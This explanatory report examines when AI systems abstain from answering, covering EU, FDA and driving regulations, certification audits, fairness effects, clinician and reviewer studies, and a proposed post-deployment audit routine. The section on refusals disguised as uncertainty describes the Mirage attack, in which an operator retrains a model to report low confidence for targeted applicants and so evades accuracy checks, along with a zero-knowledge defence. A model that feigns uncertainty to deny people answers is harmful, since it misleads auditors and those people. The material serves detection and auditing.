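A month before the workshop, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would decide whether the text could classify an AI system by its impact on the product, instead of the current test of whether its output is deterministic. That change could allow language models to be used in critical work in some form.

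Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the text to the European Commission, so publication could come later. Until a final version is published, the exclusion of language models remains the published draft position.

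The final version will also be guidance. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists it as part of the EU's GMP guidelines, which use "should". But EU law requires manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice, and inspectors use the guidelines to judge whether they do. EMA's work plan limits the annex to human medicines. For veterinary medicines, the EU replaced much of its guidance in July 2026 with binding rules that use "shall", according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

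### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no clause on abstention. Its closest requirements apply to providers of high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, credit and education, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Medicines are not on the Act's list of regulated products, so a system that inspects vials will usually fall outside the high-risk category. Annex 22 would be more important for such systems.

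**Accuracy.** Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must state that level, and the measures used, in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify how to count abstentions, so in the example of 1,000 cases, a provider could truthfully report an error rate of 2% (excluding abstentions) or 16.7% (counting them as errors). *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers part of this duty with a yes-or-no item on whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented, and either figure would earn a "yes".

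Article 9 requires testing against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. These thresholds are pass marks for the whole system, so they don't determine when it should answer in an individual case.

Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that can affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A provider whose retinal reader often returns no result for patients with cataract would struggle to justify omitting that. But the article does not require the provider to state the no-result rate, and a general warning about poor images might be enough.

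**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. This lets a person reject an answer but doesn't require the system to withhold one. A person can overrule a wrong answer only after suspecting it is wrong, which is harder when errors look plausible, as they did to the quality team at Bhandari's client. An abstention draws attention to the case.

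The Act comes closest to requiring abstention in its provisions on robustness. Article 15 allows for backup or fail-safe plans, and recital 75 mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it operates outside set boundaries. Both present such measures as one possible solution. If a provider finds in its risk assessment that the system's guesses could cause serious harm, an abstention option would be a sensible way to comply, but the provider could choose another.

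### Application dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties have not started to apply. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by product safety law. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group. Under Article 111, most systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A retinal reader sold before August 2028 could therefore stay outside these duties for years.

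The same regulation could also narrow them. The Commission may limit specific AI Act requirements for products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component", one of the terms that determine whether a system is high-risk. AI that only handles aspects of quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as one.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, and they missed a deadline of August 2025. Following the standards will be voluntary, but a system that complies with a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). A standard could settle how to count abstentions when declaring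 accuracy. Without one, each provider can choose its own method.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, the assessment of serious risks, but they don't require a model to abstain when it lacks an answer.

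### FDA conditions for devices that can return no result

When the FDA authorises the first device of a new type, it sets conditions, called "special controls", that later devices of that type must also meet.

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR in 2018 led to 21 CFR 886.1100, the regulation on retinal diagnostic software. Manufacturers must test sensitivity, specificity and predictive values "across the range of available device outcomes", and the label must summarise performance for each output, with confidence intervals. This seems to require manufacturers to describe an "insufficient quality" output too. But the listed measures don't show how often a product returns no result, and the regulation doesn't mention that rate. The FDA has still published it for several retinal diagnostic devices.

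Other conditions in the regulation make missing results less likely. The manufacturer must supply a training programme on taking good images, test whether the training works, and warn users about factors that spoil an image. It must also warn on the label that advising patients to get follow-up care is critical. The more specific instruction to retest or refer anyone without a result comes from IDx-DR's own documents, so another product's instructions could differ.

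The regulation on consumer ECG software, 21 CFR 870.2345, comes closer to a rule on the no-result rate. Clinical tests must show that the product can obtain an ECG "of sufficient quality for display and analysis" under the expected conditions of use, but the regulation sets no pass mark. The manufacturer must also show that people can interpret the output and understand when to seek medical care from the labelling alone. This protects someone with chest pain who might otherwise take "inconclusive" to mean that nothing is wrong.

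Triage software examines hospital scans for signs of an emergency, such as a stroke, and alerts a specialist when it finds any. If no alert arrives, the software may have found nothing, or it may have been unable to read the scan. 21 CFR 892.2080 requires the label to describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality, but doesn't require a "not analysed" message, which would let the specialist tell an unread scan from one with no findings.

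None of these regulations contains a numerical limit on errors. The targets in IDx-DR's trial applied only to that trial. Later products usually have to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so the earlier product's performance can act as an informal minimum. Clause 4.3 of Annex 22 is similar, but the comparison there is with the people the system replaces. If the earlier product's sensitivity looks better because it excludes patients without a result, a later manufacturer has little reason to include them. The FDA's 2007 guidance advises against discarding such cases, but it isn't binding.

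The FDA is stricter about AI in drug factories. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and production records. According to The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the letter said that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". An "undecided" flag could still show that person where to look most closely, but they would have to check the other outputs too. The FDA has not explained how much review is enough, according to the article.

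### Automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It specifies a fallback because a car travelling at 130 km/h can't simply stop steering, whereas a retinal reader can return no result without immediate harm to the patient. The regulation binds carmakers seeking approval in places that apply it, including the EU and Japan. The United States isn't a party to the agreement behind it.

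The fallback has three steps:

1. The system signals the driver to take over when it detects that it can't continue. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must do this early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and strengthens the warning after no more than four seconds.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

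The regulation sets a target of braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds of waiting and at least another 160 metres while braking. The system must therefore remain competent for nearly 20 seconds, and more than half a kilometre, after it decides to give up control. This means it has to recognise its limits before it reaches them, whereas a medical image reader can abstain as soon as it becomes unsure.

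Stopping is also risky, because other drivers may hit a car standing in a motorway lane. Under Chow's rule, the loss from abstaining is therefore higher than for an unread photograph, which lowers the confidence level at which it is better to continue. Asking the driver to take over is usually safer than stopping, but that depends on the driver being awake and ready, so the system must monitor whether the driver is available.

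The regulation sets a standard for errors but no limit on how often a system may hand back control. The system must not cause collisions that a competent and careful human driver could reasonably foresee and prevent. The car must also record each request to take over and each minimum risk manoeuvre. An investigator can use those records to count how often the system reached its limits, though the carmaker doesn't have to publish a rate.

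Fully driverless vehicles have no driver to fall back on, so the EU's rules for them, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the vehicle to bring itself to a state of minimal risk. The rules also suggest an overall safety target of one death per ten million hours of operation. This target is indicative and covers every kind of failure, so it doesn't limit how often the vehicle may stop.

Vehicles and aircraft have their own safety laws, which the AI Act affects only indirectly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements contain no fallback procedure as detailed as the one for lane keeping.

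### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

Product certification can go further than the law requires. TÜV AUSTRIA began developing its audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019, and its auditors have since used it on AI systems in operation. The catalogue covers secure software development, system performance, and ethics and data privacy. It is meant to turn the AI Act's broad duties into criteria that an auditor can test.

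Schweighofer and colleagues describe three core performance requirements. The developer needs a precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the population of cases on which the system will work. Every functional property that an auditor can measure must have a minimum performance level, set according to risk. The system must then pass a statistical test on independent samples from the domain.

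None of the three mentions abstention, but each affects it. For a retinal reader, a good definition of the domain would cover the cameras, the patients and whether staff use drops to widen the pupils. It would make clear which cases are out of scope, so that the software should abstain on them. The definition also affects the no-result rate a clinic should expect. IDx-DR's rate was far lower in its US trial than at the German centre, which didn't use drops, so a certificate based on the trial population would have been a poor guide to the German one.

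The requirement for minimum performance would let an auditor set a minimum coverage as well as an error limit, since coverage is easy to measure. Schweighofer and colleagues define the risk R of a model f as its average loss over the domain:

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here x is a case, y is the true answer, p gives the probabilities of cases and answers, and L is the loss from the model's output f(x). If that output can be "cannot determine", the auditor must assign it a loss, as under Chow's rule.

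Independent samples guard against data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the developer or the model during training. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found that leakage is a common problem, along with poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of controls for changes in the data. A leak could make both the answers and the confidence score look better than they are, so a threshold chosen from that score would let through too many errors in use.

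The scheme is voluntary. Schweighofer and colleagues include staff of TÜV AUSTRIA and its joint venture TRUSTIFAI, so the paper is the organisations' own account of their method, not an outside evaluation. Passing the audit doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that presumption depends on European standards that are still missing.

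## Auditing abstention after deployment

A certification test normally ends when the system answers or abstains. After deployment, the operator may have its own reasons for turning people away, and someone has to decide the cases on which the system abstains. An auditor therefore has to follow up on abstentions as well as answers.

### Refusals disguised as uncertainty

An operator can artificially lower a model's confidence for people it wants to turn away. In an example from *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), a lender labels such applicants "uncertain" and sends them to a slow review with demanding requirements. Some give up, and regulators see fewer refusals. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention".

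An attack called Mirage retrains a model to spread its probabilities almost evenly over the possible answers, with slightly more on the right one, for targeted people only. The model's best guess usually stays the same while its confidence falls, so checking accuracy alone doesn't reveal the attack. Checking calibration can, because the model is now right far more often than its confidence implies. If it reports 60% confidence for each of 100 applicants and is right about 94 of them, its calibration is off by 34 percentage points.

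The table shows three of the tests. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Targeted group | Accuracy before / after | Average calibration error before / after | Calibration error at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan (2% of cases) | 91.7% / 91.8% | 0.9 / 2.9 | 11 |
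| High income | Married people in professional jobs (8%) | 85.0% / 84.9% | 1.1 / 2.3 | 9 |
| Age, from a photograph | White men (23%) | 56.9% / 57.0% | 6.7 / 17.3 | 33 |

The loan model's average error stayed small because the attack affected so few people. An auditor should therefore check each level of confidence separately.

The lender may not want to hand over its model, and the auditor can't take the lender's figures on trust. Confidential Guardian, the proposed defence, addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and the lender commits to a model so that it can't swap in another during the check. The lender then proves that the confidence scores come from that model and that the calibration error at every confidence level is below a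 public limit, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The proof took about 0.4 seconds per reference case for the loan model and an estimated 333 seconds for the photograph model. At those speeds, 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the photograph model.

The method works only if the reference cases include the people the operator has targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people from the reference cases, the attack became much harder to detect. A milder attack is also harder to detect, but it is less useful to the operator because it separates the targeted people less cleanly from everyone else. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but not proof of intent. The operator also has to use the same committed model for real applicants, or it could pass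 the audit with an unmanipulated model and run another.

A calibration test also can't reveal that a lender neglected to collect good data about a group. The model's predictions for that group may be uncertain but well calibrated, so the model could still pass.

### How one threshold can widen the gap between groups

Abstention can fall unevenly across groups even when nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases in the running example come from group B, for which the system was less accurate from the start.

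| | Group A (900 cases) | Group B (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if forced to answer | 45 (5%) | 35 (35%) |
| Abstentions | 85 (9%) | 65 (65%) |
| Cases answered | 815 | 35 |
| Errors among those answers | 3 (0.4%) | 14 (40%) |

The overall error rate still falls from 8% to 2%. But almost two-thirds of group B get no answer, and the rest are more likely to get a wrong answer than if the system had never abstained.

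A threshold removes the least confident answers, so it helps a group only if the errors in that group tend to be less confident than the right answers. That fails when a model has learned a shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of chest X-rays that show fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

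Jones and colleagues tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the threshold for answering rose, average accuracy improved on all five. Accuracy for the worst-performing group fell steadily in a test of recognising hair colour and went up and down in three others. In the fifth test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but the worst-performing group improved least. When the model answered half the cases in that test instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for that group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap from 12 percentage points to 20.

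They also proved a rule for when this happens. Each case gets a score equal to the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If a group's scores form a symmetrical, roughly bell-shaped curve, a higher threshold raises the group's accuracy when it started above 50% and lowers it when it started below. Group B started at 65%, so its scores would have to be lopsided, with extra confident errors. The worst-off group in the X-ray data had scores that were lopsided in this way.

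The most effective remedy in the study was to train the underlying model to reduce error for whichever group it served worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group at a similar rate. This training requires a group label for each training case, which a developer may not have.

### Fairer ways to abstain

A later paper, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), changes the rule for abstaining. It used models that predict whether someone has a high income. When an ordinary confidence threshold was set so that one model answered 80% of cases, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners it wrongly classed as low earners fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The gap in this share between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than without abstention.

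Their alternative, IFAC, also checks for predictions that seem unfair. It determines whether a person belongs to a group that the model tends to treat worse, then compares people like them inside and outside the favoured group. If a prediction looks unfair but the model is confident, IFAC abstains and shows the comparison to a reviewer. This reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points, with 80% accuracy.

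In one example, the model predicted a low income for two black women in management. Many of the white men whom IFAC compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might accept the prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, so a reviewer might overturn it. Lenders and colleagues did not test how real reviewers would use these explanations. IFAC also reverses any low-confidence prediction that looks unfair without human review, so an auditor should examine those cases separately.

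*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a wider comparison, found that abstention reduced errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between groups. The best methods on five of its six fairness measures did not abstain.

An operator could instead fix the abstention rate for each group, as *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) proposes. That would stop a system from abstaining on 65% of group B, but it can't make a poor model accurate. If the system could abstain on only 15 members of group B, it would still give at least 20 wrong answers to the other 85. The method also assumes that someone accurately and fairly handles the cases where the system abstains.

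*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds penalise small groups for having little data. Its method uses evidence from the larger groups they belong to and abstains only when that evidence rules out every fair prediction.

Unequal abstention may also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses hypothetical lending and sentencing systems under UK law. An abstention threshold that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, such as longer waits and less consistent decisions. The operator would then have to show that abstaining is a proportionate way to reduce errors, and that recalibrating the model or setting separate thresholds would not be enough.

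On legal grounds, Sargeant and colleagues prefer a third option, showing the reviewer every prediction and marking the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, so that everyone goes through the same process. They concede that it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions, and experiments with reviewers give some reason to doubt that it does.

### How reviewers decide abstained cases

The best medical evidence comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 US clinicians each to choose treatments in nine written cases, based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. Half of the other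 six included a prediction marked as potentially harmful. In those six cases, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the correct ones.

The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
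|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI. They may have taken the AI's abstention on heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that an abstention was not a prediction either way. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might help, but the study was too small to test the difference between these groups.

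Some of the gap between 62% and 55% could be chance, and fatigue may have contributed because the cases without AI always came first. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, whereas a real outside gate would let some wrong ones through. Even so, the rise in missed treatments undermines the common assumption in simulations that people decide abstained cases as well as they would if there were no AI. The loss that Chow's rule assigns to an abstention should include any such effect on people's decisions.

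Telling people that an AI system abstained can also improve their accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had abstained on all the photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had abstained, perhaps because they looked harder. When they saw both the notice and the AI's guess, a combination that resembles the yellow flag, the published averages imply that they were right about 59% of the time.

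The two studies differ in how much the AI withheld. The photograph task had one question, so when the AI abstained, people got no prediction at all. The clinicians saw predictions for some conditions but not others, which makes it easier to mistake a missing prediction for a negative one.

Whether reviewers should see the AI's withheld guess depends on how often it is right. In the photograph study, with no notice, seeing the guess raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, so showing the guess helps only if the AI is right on more than about 63% of the cases it withholds. In the running example the AI is right on 58% of those cases, which favours hiding the guess, but under an attack like Mirage it could be right on over 90%, which would favour showing it. The study measured these effects on members of the public looking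 at wildlife photographs, so a hospital would need to measure its own.

Abstained cases also tend to be hard for people. Participants were right on about 66% of the photographs that the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. An operator that estimates reviewers' accuracy from ordinary cases will therefore probably overestimate their accuracy on abstained ones.

### Rising workload

Neither experiment varied how much work the reviewers had. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing medical imaging benchmarks don't test fairness, abstention and workload together. Even a small rise in abstentions can matter. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and its reviewers can handle 160. They keep up with 150 abstentions a day, but if abstentions rise to 200, the backlog grows by 40 a day, and after 20 working days 800 people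 are waiting for a decision.

The reviewers could stop the backlog from growing by spending a fifth less time on each case, but they would probably make more mistakes, and the 800 people would still be waiting. The operator could also lower the threshold so the system answers more doubtful cases itself. The system's own error rate would not reflect longer waits or rushed reviews.

A low abstention rate can save reviewers a lot of work. Bondi and colleagues estimated that if the AI abstained on 1% of the photographs, people would review about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. Medical products often abstain far more. At the German diabetes centre, IDx-DR gave no result for a third of the patients.

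### An audit routine

An auditor can do most of the following checks from the system's log if the log keeps each withheld answer and the reason for withholding it. The routine is a proposal that builds on the studies above.

The auditor starts with the abstention rate, broken down by reason. A rise in "insufficient quality" at one clinic points to a problem with its cameras or staff, and a rise in "out of scope" points to a change in the patients it receives. If abstentions for low confidence become more common at every clinic, either the cases or the system has changed.

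The same breakdown by group shows which groups get fewer answers, but a difference between groups doesn't prove that the system is faulty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly. Abstention rates were 19% to 22% for every gender category, but they were 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

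Small groups produce false alarms. If a system abstains on 10 of a group's 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 41%, so the auditor can't tell whether it differs from an overall rate of 15%. If it abstains on 100 of 400 cases, the true rate is almost certainly above 20%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size and show when there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

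Next, experts re-examine a random sample of answered cases and a random sample of abstained ones. They shouldn't know what the system answered or whether it abstained, since both can affect their judgement. The answered cases show whether the certified error limit still holds. If the limit is 3% and the experts find 15 errors in 300 answers, the system has probably exceeded it, because a system with a 3% error rate would make 15 or more errors only about 4% of the time. This check is necessary even if the abstention rate hasn't changed. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from their lists of answers, one model still answered most of the questions, and all of those answers were wrong.

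An auditor can use the abstained cases to check how often the withheld answers would have been right. In the running example, the figure is 58%. If it is 94% for one group, the system is denying good answers to that group, whether through tampering or poor calibration. This test for strategic abstention is simpler than a cryptographic proof, but the operator has to let the auditor see genuine withheld answers. The auditor can also compare the experts' decisions with those of the ordinary reviewers, which would reveal problems such as the missed treatments in the clinicians' study.

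Nobody can observe whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, so the right answer may never be known. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that measuring fairness only among accepted people can hide unfairness towards the rest, and that a lender could train its system to look fair on that measure. The auditor can use a second model to estimate the missing outcomes, but that model's errors will affect the result.

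The auditor also needs a dated record of every threshold change, with the reason and the person who approved it. A threshold that drops soon after a backlog builds up suggests the operator accepted more errors to reduce the queue. Suppose the abstention rate has risen from 15% last year to 22% now. The auditor can run last year's cases through the current system. If it abstains on 22% of them, the operator has changed the threshold or the model. If it still abstains on 15%, the incoming cases have probably changed.

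Finally, the auditor follows each abstained case to its outcome. Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from one group, approves 120, refuses 40 and marks 40 as "uncertain". Its official refusal rate is 20%. If 6 of the 40 uncertain applicants eventually get a loan, 4 are refused and 30 give up, then 74 of the 200 applicants, or 37%, end up without a loan. If applicants in other groups give up far less often, the review process may be causing people in this group to drop out.

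In medicine, auditors should check how many patients without a result go on to see a specialist. In the US trial of IDx-DR, 10 of the 33 people without a result had the disease the system screens for. If a clinic lost track of half of such patients, it would miss about five people with the disease for every 33 abstentions, and neither the product's published sensitivity nor its abstention rate would show this.
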